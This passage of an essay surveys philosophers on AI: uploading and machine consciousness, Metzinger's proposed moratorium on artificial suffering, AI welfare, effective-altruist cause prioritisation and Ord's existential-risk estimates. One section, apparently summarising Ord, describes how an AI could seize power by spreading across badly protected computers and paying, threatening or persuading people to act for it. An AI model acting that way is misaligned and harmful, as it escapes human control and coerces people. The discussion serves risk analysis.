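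Gradual uploading suggests a more hopeful answer. Suppose that silicon circuits replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month. After one month he is surely still Dave, and no later month seems different in kind, so he should still be Dave after 100 months, when none of the original brain is left. Otherwise, either one month's replacement killed him or he died gradually. But the matter in our brains is also replaced over the years, and few people think that this is slowly killing them. If replacement over 100 months is safe, it should also be safe over a few hours, or even a few seconds. If the process can be as fast as we like, it is hard to see why replacing the whole brain at once should be fatal.

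These two arguments about destructive uploading have opposite conclusions, so at least one is wrong. Chalmers thought the pessimist's best reply to the second was that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks we replace over many years is plausibly the same ship, but one we build from scratch to the same plan is not. He was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leaned towards optimism about the destructive kind, but would hesitate before trying it.

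In a 2012 commentary on Chalmers's article, the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted that we could survive either kind. They argued that destructive uploading could put a person in Australia at one moment and in the United States the next, without passing through anywhere in between, and that objects don't move like that. Chalmers replied that a university can, since Yale could have moved to New Haven by decree without being anywhere along the road. His example shows that some objects can move this way, but a university is largely a matter of rules and agreements, and people may not be.

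Corabi and Schneider objected that gradual uploading could let the same stream of consciousness continue in two places at once, and that one person can't become two. Chalmers thought that this misdescribed the process. Each new part has to work together with what is left of the brain, so two complete copies couldn't simply grow side by side. If somebody did manage to split the process, it would be another case like Parfit's divided brain, which is puzzling even without uploading. That seems a fair reply, but the pessimist can still say that a person who divides ceases to exist.

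### What would count as extinction

Imagine that all eight billion people choose destructive uploading. To an outside observer, the result would look the same whichever theory is right.

| If the uploads are | Who has died | Who is left |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious, and the same people | Nobody | The same eight billion people, without their old bodies |
| Conscious, but different people | Everyone | Eight billion new people with our memories |
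| Not conscious | Everyone | Nobody, though the machines behave as we did |

*Homo sapiens* is biologically extinct in every case, but the cases differ under Bostrom's definition of existential risk. If the uploads are conscious, intelligent life goes on and may keep its potential, so there need be no existential catastrophe even if everyone alive today has died. How far the new lives would make up for the loss of the old ones depends on how we value people who don't yet exist.

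If the uploads are not conscious, it is less clear how the definition applies, because they would still be intelligent in Chalmers's behavioural sense. To call this future a catastrophe, we have to add that humanity's potential includes having experiences. Leslie clearly thought it does, since he worried that our successors might not be conscious.

It would be hard to notice such a mistake. Chalmers expected that once people had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behaved normally, few would seriously doubt that these friends and relatives were conscious or that they were still the same people. He is probably right, but people would be just as convinced if uploading destroyed consciousness, and by the time anyone discovered this, there might be no conscious people left to reverse the change.

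Philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive uploading, but more think not. In 2020, Chalmers and David Bourget sent the PhilPapers Survey to 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. Of the roughly 1,000 who gave a view on replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54.2 per cent said that this would be death and 27.5 per cent said that it would be survival.

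The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact physical copy from new matter. 40.1 per cent said this was death and 35.2 per cent said it was survival. The copy would have a living brain, so doubts about whether machines can be conscious don't apply. This suggests that most of the pessimism about uploading comes from doubts about copying, and a smaller part from doubts about computers. However, slightly different groups answered the two questions.

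People's answers also depend on what they think a person is. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, philosophers who tied identity to psychological continuity chose survival over death in the teletransporter by 67 per cent to 22, while those who tied it to the body or brain chose death by 70 per cent to 12.

The 2020 survey also asked which kinds of thing have some conscious members. Of those who answered, 3.4 per cent included the AI systems of the time and 82.4 per cent ruled them out, while 39.2 per cent included future AI systems and 26.8 per cent ruled them out.

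Newer results are similar. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, who received 247 responses from people recruited through two consciousness conferences in 2025. Six per cent selected current AI and 39 per cent selected future AI. The survey had no "unsure" option, so people who left a box empty may not have meant "no".

A smaller group was more open to the idea. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 people with relevant expertise how likely it was that various kinds of computer could in principle have experiences. The median probability was 70 per cent for machine-learning systems and higher for brain simulations. Possibility in principle is a weak claim, however, and we can't infer from these answers when such a system might exist.

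### Metzinger's moratorium

Chalmers's preferred future would contain many conscious machines, but Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz in Germany, wants to prevent anyone from making them for now. He came to the subject from research on the self. According to his self-model theory, the brain builds a model of the whole organism. People ordinarily can't experience this model as a model, so it seems to them that they are what it describes.

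Metzinger had been making the case for more than a decade, including in a 2017 lecture at the European Parliament, before he set it out fully in *Artificial Suffering* (2021). He proposed a worldwide ban, until 2050, on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Under his proposal, governments could lift the ban earlier or extend it as knowledge improved, and should meanwhile fund research into what suffering is.

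Metzinger argues that we should never risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might eventually far outnumber humans, and if they suffered, we might be unable to undo the harm. We have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to machines, so nobody can calculate the risk. Metzinger thinks it is wrong to run a risk this big when we can't calculate it.

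If a company made a million copies of a system that suffered, and ran each one a thousand times faster than a human brain, the copies would together go through the equivalent of a billion years of suffering every year.

Metzinger calls the possible creation of machines that suffer a second "explosion" of suffering. The first was evolution, which produced animals that suffer because suffering drives them to learn. He worries that companies might build such machines for the same reason, if a system that can't escape its own distress turns out to learn faster. This could happen without anyone being cruel, and even if the machine did its job perfectly.

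Metzinger's earlier theory helps to show how engineers might avoid this. He lists four conditions that he thinks any system must meet before it can suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences its states as its own.
- Some of those states are bad for it, in the sense that it wants them to end.
- It can't experience its self-model as a model, and so can't step back from those states.

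If engineers can reliably prevent any one of these, the machine can't suffer. For example, they might build a robot that always experiences its self-model as a model. It could register that its battery was failing and respond, but the failure wouldn't feel like something happening to *it*. Agarwal and Edelman considered a design like this in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) and warned that it would need more computation and might work less efficiently, which would give companies a reason to avoid it.

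This solution works only if the theory behind it is right. If a creature without a self-model can feel pain, a machine without one might suffer while its makers felt sure it couldn't. Metzinger offers the list as a first working concept, and he is right to pair it with a ban.

If functionalists are right, an upload of a human brain would meet all four conditions, because humans do. Metzinger's ban would therefore postpone the integration that Chalmers hoped for. Their values also differ, since Metzinger thinks preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness. But even someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy minds could accept a 29-year ban. If each year of delay wastes about a billionth of the future, as Bostrom assumes, the ban would waste about three parts in 100 million, provided it really ended.

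It is hard to decide what to ban, because studying which machines could suffer may be the only way to avoid building one but might also, as Metzinger admits, produce the first. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) supports stopping or slowing deliberate attempts to build conscious AI, but identifies the main problem as deciding which research to include. It argues that such a ban would be more feasible than a general ban on AI research, and would be unlikely to start a race because the benefits of conscious AI are unclear.

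That last point seems too hopeful, because Metzinger expects suffering to be commercially useful if it speeds up learning. Butlin and Lappas report that some researchers might try to make AI conscious because they expect this to make it more capable or safer. They add that companies could create conscious systems by accident, so they want organisations doing the most advanced AI research to adopt public principles on consciousness, including those with no interest in studying it.

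*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the argument itself unsound and says that it rests on a category error. But Metzinger claims only that we don't know whether machines can suffer, so to refute him a critic has to show that they can't. The philosopher Leonard Dung raises a problem for the research half of the proposal. In *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (2023), he argues that any approach should do good, tell us what to do, be feasible and fit what we know. He thinks that plans to reduce the risk through better science tend not to meet these standards. Philosophers and scientists may well still disagree about consciousness in 2050.

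### Language models and AI welfare

In 2023 Chalmers asked whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are conscious. As Butlin and Lappas summarise it, he looked at four possible signs: the models can say they are conscious, they seem conscious to some users, they converse well, and they have some general intelligence. He didn't think any of these was strong evidence yet.

This is consistent with his argument about uploading. An upload's reports would come from the same organisation that produces ours, whereas a language model learns from human writing and so can repeat what people say about their experiences without being organised like a person.

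He then listed things that the models of the time were said to lack, including biology, senses, a body, a model of themselves and unified goals. He thought their successors were reasonably likely to have most of these, other than biology, within ten years. He put the probability of conscious successors within a decade at 25 per cent or more, though he warned against taking the exact numbers too seriously. Also in 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. They found no system with more than a few, but thought that engineers could probably implement most of the indicators with existing techniques. They assumed that the right computations are enough for consciousness, which the biological theorists deny.

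Metzinger's moratorium covers research that "knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. Anyone who accepts an estimate like Chalmers's, of one in four, knows that ordinary work on better language models carries that risk. A ban that seemed to affect a few specialised laboratories would therefore stop most of the leading AI companies. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* argues that today's systems, as people ordinarily use them, aren't conscious, although a sufficiently different machine could be. On that view, the ban wouldn't apply to these companies for now.

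Researchers who study AI welfare ask what we would owe to a conscious system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that consciousness would make it much harder to deny that a system matters morally, particularly if the system can suffer. But familiar moral rules are hard to apply to AI. Butlin and Lappas ask whether deleting such a system would be like killing an animal, how to count systems that exist in many copies, and whether training is more like education or brainwashing. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be acceptable to create AI that is happy to serve us.

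These questions complicate the effort to keep AI under control. Early systems might be tested in a virtual world and turn out badly. Chalmers thought that switching them off would be "a form of genocide" if they were conscious, and suggested slowing the simulation down instead. At a thousandth of the normal speed, less than nine hours would pass inside for every year outside, which would give people time to think without killing anybody. Confinement and retraining would also need a justification if the machines had interests of their own. People's right to protect themselves may provide a good one, but somebody who thinks only about human safety will overlook the need for it.

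We could also make the opposite mistake and care about machines that feel nothing. Butlin and Lappas fear that campaigns for AI rights could provoke a bitter backlash and waste money and concern that people need. They also worry that belief in conscious AI could make more people agree with the AI pioneer Richard Sutton that we should "not fear the inevitable succession from humans to ...". If people gave up the future to machines that had no experiences, nobody would benefit.

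## Practical ethics and the choice of which problem to work on

Toby Ord and William MacAskill came to AI from the question of how well-off people can best help the poor, which they took from Peter Singer. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, discussed nine million refugees from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but the world had given about £65 million. Britain had given less than £15 million, but had already spent £275 million developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

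Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. He thought this duty doesn't depend on how far away the person in need is, or on how many other people could help. If everyone gave £5, there might be enough money to help refugees, but not everyone will, so a person who gives more than £5 prevents more suffering.

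### From distant people to future people

If distance in miles doesn't matter morally, it is hard to see why distance in years should. Singer conceded that we may be better at judging what a nearby person needs and at providing it, though he thought that fast transport and trained aid workers had removed this excuse for not helping people in Bengal. The problem remains for people in the year 3000, because we can't find out from them whether our help reached them. MacAskill hesitated for years to prioritise the distant future, partly because he doubted that anyone could predictably improve it.

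The child in Singer's pond example already exists, whereas if humanity dies out, later generations will never exist to suffer from it. Singer's principle therefore supports protecting future people from pollution or a permanent dictatorship, which would harm whoever was alive, but counting their absence as a loss requires a further view about the value of possible lives, like the one Beckstead defended.

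Ord thinks several moral traditions lead to the same conclusion about extinction. In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, an interview with Wiblin (2017), he borrowed Edmund Burke's idea that society is a partnership between generations. Each generation inherits knowledge and institutions, improves them and passes them on, and ours could be the first to ruin the project. He also argued from virtue that if humanity could last a billion years, risking that for one better century would be like a person risking their whole life for the next few minutes.

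Someone who refuses to add up happiness across generations can accept both arguments. The arguments explain why extinction would be terrible, but they don't help anyone decide how to divide money between preventing it and fighting malaria.

### Ord's arithmetic of giving

Singer mainly asked how much we should give, while Ord asked where the money should go and found that this could matter even more. His example in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord 2013) is a $40,000 budget for fighting blindness. It could pay for one guide dog in the United States, or for surgery to cure more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness caused by trachoma, an eye infection.

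Comparing treatments for different illnesses requires a common unit. Health economists use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which counts years lost to early death and adds a fraction of each year lived with a disability. Ord reported that 108 treatments and programmes prevented between 0.02 and 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. The same money would therefore do 15,000 times as much good in the best programme as in the worst. He acknowledged that the estimates might be poor, but pointed out that even if the best programmes were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, the best would still do 150 times as much good.

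That allowance was too small in at least one case. In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell found that spreadsheet errors had made deworming, one of the programmes in the same data, look about 100 times as cost-effective as it was. The published figure was equivalent to about 290 DALYs per $1,000, near the top of Ord's range, and the corrected one to about 3, below the median. Ord's general point still holds, since some programmes really are far better than others. But the top item on a list of rough estimates is quite likely to be there because of an error.

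Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in November 2009. Members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. According to Giving What We Can, 64 people joined in the first year and pledged $21 million between them. The society became part of a wider movement, effective altruism, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can.

### What changed their minds

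In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) recalls that he turned to the long-term future "only reluctantly", because there was so much suffering in the present and the future seemed abstract. He gradually decided that the risks to the future were just as real and urgent as poverty, and more neglected. He also thought future people might be even less able to protect themselves than the poorest people alive. By 2017 he was writing a book on the subject.

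Ord's publications suggest that he knew about extinction risks well before they became his main concern, and that his reluctance was about where to put his effort. He wrote a paper with Bostrom in 2006 about human enhancement. In 2008, a year before he founded his society to fight poverty, he and two colleagues discussed the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. They argued that when scientists calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that their calculation is wrong may matter more than the result.

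MacAskill first read Singer's essay at eighteen, according to *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism, & The Case for Longtermism* (2022). He took about seven years to accept longtermism, and until then preferred to fight poverty and disease in ways whose results he could see. He told Publishers Weekly, in *Future People Count* (2022), that he came to see concern for future generations as a continuation of the movements for women's rights and civil rights, because future people can't vote, lobby or bargain with us. When the podcast host Ferriss asked which books had influenced him, his list included Singer's *Practical Ethics* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Both writers therefore had some influence on his interest in AI.

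### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare problems with a three-part test. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, trace it to the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder. The Oxford mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a version in which the three parts multiply together:

- **Importance:** how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
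- **Tractability:** what share of the problem a 1 per cent increase in resources would solve.
- **Neglectedness:** by what percentage an extra sum of money, or an extra person, would increase those resources.

The product is how much good the extra money or person would do. For example, a donor might have $1 million to spend on either malaria or AI safety. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and the world spends about $4 billion a year fighting it. For AI, the example assumes a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive, and a safety research budget of $200 million.

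| | Malaria | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving the whole problem | 600,000 | 800 million (expected) |
| Increase in resources from $1 million | 0.025% | 0.5% |
| Share solved by each 1% increase | 1% | 0.01% |
| Lives saved by $1 million | 150 | 40,000 |

AI safety is well ahead, even though the table ignores future generations. It stays ahead even if we make the risk ten times smaller and the existing budget ten times bigger, which reduces the 40,000 lives to 400.

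The problem is in the third row. The figure for AI safety means that doubling the budget would remove about 1 per cent of the risk, but it could as easily have been any other small number.

Researchers can test bed nets by comparing villages with and without them, but they can't compare worlds with and without an extra year of AI safety research. If the true figure for AI safety were about 270 times lower, the money would do more good spent on malaria. If the research helped companies build dangerous systems sooner, the money would do harm. The result therefore depends on the assumption about tractability, which has the least evidence behind it. Counting future generations would make the AI figure far larger, but it wouldn't make the research more likely to work.

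This way of thinking makes AI one of several problems that compete for the same people and money. If donors multiply the budget for AI safety by ten, the next million achieves a tenth as much, and another problem may become a better use of the money even though AI is as dangerous as before. Beard and Torres write that many effective altruists chose AI safety because it seemed tractable and neglected, not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe. Climate change, for instance, already had far more people working on it. MacAskill helped found 80,000 Hours, a charity named after the number of hours in a typical career, which applies the same reasoning to careers and advises people on where their work would add the most.

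Neglectedness can mislead, though. A problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it, and then an extra person adds very little. The test accounts for this only if the people using it estimate tractability honestly.

### One in ten

Ord did think AI was the biggest danger. In *The Precipice* he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years from each of several causes:

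| Cause | Chance |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including others | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total risk. If the dangers are independent, removing AI would lower the total from one in six to about one in 14.

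The small numbers at the top have the best support. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had posed a 1 per cent risk in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 540 million. The natural risk must therefore be much lower. Bostrom's worry about what survivors can learn from their own survival applies to this argument, and so does Thomas's reply.

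AI has no such record, so Ord combined two judgements. He put the chance that somebody creates something more intelligent than humanity this century at 50 per cent, roughly in line with surveys of AI experts and of the public. If that happens, he gave humanity an 80 per cent chance of staying in charge of its future, and so a 20 per cent chance of losing control. Multiplying 50 per cent by 20 per cent gives a 10 per cent chance that humanity loses control of its future in this way.

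The argument behind the 20 per cent, much like Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, is that a more intelligent machine would take away the advantage that puts us in charge. Ord added that the people trying to give AI suitable goals find it extremely difficult. He also feared that people would disagree about whether a system was safe, and that the developers who happened to think the risk was small would be the ones who built it.

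An AI wouldn't need robots to gain power. Ord pointed out that Hitler and Stalin each started with the power of one person and gained most of the rest by influencing other people. An AI could spread across badly protected computers and then pay, threaten or persuade people to act for it.

Ord accepts that such a machine might keep humans alive, perhaps because they were the most interesting thing within reach. He would still call that an existential catastrophe, because people would have lost any say in their future.

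He described one in six as his best guess, allowing for the efforts people will make once the danger is more obvious. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks, his estimate would be about one in three.

### What Ord has said since

In February 2024, in the talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of his main figures had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the picture for AI was mixed.

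When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents trained to win, and their training taught them nothing about human values. Language models had since overtaken them. These were trained on a vast amount of text about what people approve of, so Ord thought the problem was now how to make a machine care about ethics rather than how to inform it about ethics. Language models were also not agents by nature, though he expected people to turn them into agents. On the negative side, the biggest technology companies had started to race each other. He welcomed the new interest from governments.

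In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubled the pace of scientific progress. He gave no new estimate of the risk, but a median of 2038 implies that the chance of such AI arriving this century is well above 50 per cent. If that chance were 80 per cent and the second judgement hadn't changed, multiplying the two would give a risk of 16 per cent instead of 10.

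Ord now wants a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society decided there was a compelling case for lifting it. He prefers this to a pause, since people expect a pause to end. He concedes that a moratorium could backfire if computing power piled up in the meantime and many developers were waiting just below the limit.

### MacAskill and values that never change

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued from three premises: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives go better. Besides extinction, he worried about value lock-in, in which one set of values comes to govern the world and lasts for an extremely long time.

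So far, no ideology has lasted forever. Dictators die, their successors disagree, soldiers change sides, and rival countries offer other ways to live. Advanced AI could remove each of these sources of change. A ruler with AI soldiers and police wouldn't need anyone's consent. Software can also be copied exactly, so a system built to enforce certain values could go on enforcing them long after its makers had died.

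Making values permanent could do harm even if they aren't monstrous. MacAskill argued that the abolition of slavery was far from inevitable and owed a lot to particular campaigners. If a society had made its values permanent in 1700, slavery might have survived. Our own values probably also contain mistakes we can't see, so he wanted to keep the world open to moral argument for as long as possible.

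This makes the risk he describes quite different from the one in Ord's one-in-ten estimate, which concerns machines that escape human control. Value lock-in could happen because machines perfectly obey someone determined to prevent change. Learning how to make AI follow instructions would reduce the risk of losing control, but might increase the risk of lock-in.

MacAskill went further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where he and Fin Moorhouse argued that once AI can do research, a century's worth of technological change might happen in a decade. MacAskill thought this would probably begin within three to seven years. The treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons came into force 25 years after the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. If events had moved ten times as fast, governments would have had two and a half years to agree on it.

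So a faster pace would cause trouble even if nobody lost control of the machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse listed new weapons, coups, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space among the things to prepare for. They argued against leaving all of this to well-behaved superintelligent advisers, because some of the decisions will come before such advisers exist and some of the opportunities may have closed by then.

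Ord disagrees with his old collaborator about the explosion. He finds it credible but thinks it probably won't happen, partly because research also requires choosing the right questions and inventing new concepts. But he thinks even a temporary acceleration would be dangerous, partly because society could miss the small accidents that normally lead to regulation.

### Persson and Savulescu on moral enhancement

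Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu also came to study the survival of humanity through practical ethics, though not by comparing charities. Savulescu edited a book on human enhancement with Bostrom. He and Persson argued in a 2008 paper, and again in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that our power to do harm has outgrown our morality.

They thought human moral instincts evolved in small groups with simple tools. We care about our relatives and friends, we feel more responsible for what we do than for what we fail to prevent, and a thousand deaths don't move us a thousand times as much as one. It is also much easier to do great harm than great good. One driver could kill a crowd in seconds but would rarely get the chance to save one, and modern weapons magnify this difference.

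Suppose that one person in a million would destroy humanity if they could. If 1,000 people know how, the chance that at least one of them would do it is 0.1 per cent, but if a million know how, it is 63 per cent. Making people cleverer could therefore be dangerous unless they also became more moral. Persson and Savulescu wanted scientists to look for ways to improve moral motivation, including drugs and genetic treatments if these proved safe.

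The philosopher John Harris objected that treatments to improve people's morality would take away the freedom to do wrong, which he thought virtue requires. The practical difficulties seem more serious. The people who developed the treatments and decided who should have them would have the same defective morality as everyone else. And if the danger comes from one person in a million, nearly everybody would have to be treated, including those least willing.

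Persson and Savulescu were mainly concerned with weapons of mass destruction and climate change. Their argument applies to AI as another technology that gives people power, such as when a chatbot helps a terrorist make a virus, a case Ord discussed in 2024, but not to a machine with its own goals. Kinder engineers might be more careful and less keen to race, but they would still have to work out how to give a machine the right goals.

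Ord also writes that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, but he puts his hopes in social norms. Scientists could probably clone human beings, and he thinks the main reason they don't is that they regard it as wrong. He would like AI researchers to feel the same way about the most reckless kinds of work. Cloning is an encouraging example, but the norm against it is easier to maintain because no large company expects to make large profits from it.

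### Invented precision

The product of two guesses can be mistaken for a measurement. Beard and Torres observe that effective altruists' preferred approach to probability encourages people to state precise beliefs even when they have very little evidence.

Ord replied that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks and say only that they were "serious". A reader couldn't tell whether that meant one in ten or one in a million. He meant the figures to be roughly the right size, and said that someone who put the risk from AI at 2 per cent would have reason to act in much the same way.

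He also rejected the idea that a surprising claim should be given a tiny probability until somebody proves it. He thought that the chance of losing control, if machines surpass us, is between 5 and 95 per cent. Multiplying that by his 50 per cent chance that machines do surpass us gives a range of 2.5 to 47.5 per cent. This range seems to summarise the evidence more honestly than "one in ten", and even 2.5 per cent is alarming.

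*Critical Review of The Precipice* points out that one of the book's main claims requires the present level of risk to be unusually high and unsustainable. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries. At 1 per cent, the chance rises to about 90 per cent, and our time looks much less like a precipice. Ord accepts that the dangerous period could then last much longer, though he thinks the case for reducing the risk would still be strong.

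### The poor who are alive now

*What We Owe the Future by William MacAskill* (2022), a discussion on the environmental blog Earthbound Report, complains that AI derailed a promising movement. It says that generous young people who could have been discussing education, sanitation and health in poor countries were instead arguing about who took AI seriously enough.

Ord argued that funding a guide dog when the same sum could cure 2,000 people of blindness wastes nearly all of the money's value. His reasoning makes it harder to justify funding both AI safety and malaria programmes, even if, as people usually reply, we can care about both. If $1 million really saved 40,000 lives through AI safety and 150 through malaria programmes, spending it on malaria would also waste nearly all of its value. The best reason to keep funding malaria programmes is that we know they work and don't know whether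 the AI research does.

Ord has a better answer to the charge that AI risk is only a future problem. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, including the poor. That is more than the number who died in the Second World War.

Singer accepts much of the longtermist case. In an article quoted by Beard and Torres, he, Beckstead and Matt Wage wrote that the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of all future generations, worse than the billions of painful deaths. But in a 2021 essay, *The Hinge of History*, he warned against making extinction our overriding concern, because present problems can seem almost insignificant by comparison and preventing extinction could seem to justify almost anything. He thought that helping people escape poverty and get an education was as likely as most other things to improve humanity's prospects,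 and would be worth doing even if it didn't.

In his work on AI, Singer has paid more attention to animals, which the usual arguments leave out. He and Yip Fai Tse argued in 2022 that AI ethics should include animals because AI systems already affect them, for instance on factory farms. An AI system that did exactly what most people wanted might still treat animals as badly as we do.

### Who decides

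The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, reviewing MacAskill's first book in 2015, complained that effective altruism is aimed at individual donors and does not challenge the economic system that makes some people rich and others poor. Judging projects by what one extra pound will achieve favours those that one extra pound can buy. Political movements are hard to assess this way because most of what they achieve comes from many people acting together.

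MacAskill could answer that the method allows politics if politics would do the most good. But the movement was slow to ask about the power of its own donors. 80,000 Hours (2022) introduced him that August as an adviser to the new Future Fund, which gave money to longtermist projects. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had financed the fund. FTX collapsed three months later, and a jury eventually convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

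Ord and MacAskill both write more about power now. MacAskill worries about who will control AI systems. Ord argues that the decision to build superintelligence shouldn't belong to Silicon Valley, or even to the West, and that building it would be very hard to justify if less than half of humanity thought it desirable. This objection would hold even if engineers could show that superintelligence was safe, and it doesn't depend on how much good an extra pound would do.

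## Do the starting points explain the differences?

Chalmers's interest in uploading, Ord's habit of comparing causes and Price's attraction to neglected topics all show in what they wrote about AI. This does not establish that each man's earlier research produced his view of the risk, because these philosophers also read the same few writers, and some of them worked near each other. At Oxford, Bostrom's institute shared its offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ord told Khatchadourian that Bostrom would often drop in at the end of the day, pose a problem and leave him thinking about it all night.

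### What they borrowed

Chalmers was the most open about his sources. He credited the intelligence explosion to Good and the speed explosion to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. He took a short statement of the speed argument from an essay that Yudkowsky put online in 1996, as a teenager. He wrote that others had discussed his main themes "many times before", mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found. Chalmers thanked Michael Vassar, who then ran the institute. Chalmers wanted to test the foundations of these ideas, perhaps strengthen them, and bring the ideas to the attention of philosophers and scientists.

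Bostrom's early influences are harder to identify. In his 1998 paper on superintelligence, he described AIs building better AIs but did not mention Good. He did mention the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ operations per second by scaling up from the retina. Bostrom's own upper estimate, based on counting neurons and their connections, was 10¹⁷, a thousand times higher. If computers double in speed every 12 to 18 months, they take 10 to 15 years to become a thousand times faster. Moravec's lower figure is therefore why Bostrom could say that powerful enough hardware might exist as early as 2004 instead of 2015. The people he thanked included Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, both members of the Extropian list.

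Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence in a 2012 paper that cites 22 works. Five are by philosophers writing about reason and motivation, and seven are by Omohundro, Yudkowsky or two other researchers connected with the Singularity Institute.

Price got his worry about AI from Tallinn, who had become alarmed in 2009 after reading Yudkowsky's essays, so Yudkowsky influenced Price indirectly.

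This fits Khatchadourian's description of *Superintelligence* as an attempt to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the edges of academic life. If that description is complete, the philosophers' earlier research affected only their emphasis, values and audience. That seems about right for Chalmers, who said much the same of himself, but it is less fair to Bostrom.

### An argument by email

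In December 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropian list about whether a superintelligence would be good. Yudkowsky, who was 19, thought that if morality was objective, superintelligent minds would discover it and act on it. He concluded that people should build them soon and leave the moral questions to them.

Bostrom disagreed in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and he didn't see why that should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He allowed that a clever enough mind might recognise what was good, but said that whether it would be motivated to act accordingly was "a different question".

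This early form of the orthogonality thesis came 14 years before the paper. Beard and Torres describe Bostrom's 2002 warning about badly programmed superintelligence as "echoing ideas from" Yudkowsky, but the emails suggest that Yudkowsky got this particular idea from Bostrom.

But Yudkowsky raised a good objection to building in a particular set of values. He called it "exactly the wrong answer" because someone would make a mistake. He asked how Bostrom would define "human". If the definition was too rigid, a machine that had to preserve humans might keep us alive forever and forbid us to upload our minds or even relieve our own boredom. Bostrom (1998) replied that sensible safeguards would make this less likely, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other rules by democratic decision. He admitted that if we got it wrong anyway, we might be finished.

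Bostrom and Yudkowsky each had part of the later argument. Bostrom saw that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and Yudkowsky saw how hard it is to write good goals down. Yudkowsky later stopped trusting machines to be moral and became one of the best-known pessimists about AI. By 2012 Bostrom was citing him on the difficulty of giving a machine values. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter they wrote together, covers both the safety and the moral status of thinking machines.

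Yudkowsky and Bostrom also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would have goals. Yudkowsky thought that goals were an inessential feature of human minds, which an AI could do without. In February 1999 Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently must have goals, though it needn't have emotions. A shrewd military commander may feel nothing and still know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

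Bostrom was then a doctoral student in a philosophy department, and he used a standard distinction from moral philosophy, between knowing what is good and wanting to do it. In 2012 he related his thesis to Hume and Parfit. But the distinction has nothing to do with the doomsday argument, which was his research topic. His general education in philosophy seems to have contributed more to his central premise than his specialism did. Even that is uncertain, because anyone who has known a clever but immoral person could make the same point.

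### Similar training, other conclusions

Daniel Dennett and Chalmers had the same starting point but reached different views about AI, so a starting point doesn't determine what a philosopher thinks about it. Dennett had argued for decades that having a mind depends on what a system does, so he had no objection in principle to thinking machines. In his 1978 story *Where Am I?*, a computer copy of his brain takes turns with the original at running his body. He also edited a book with Douglas Hofstadter, in whose laboratory Chalmers later studied.

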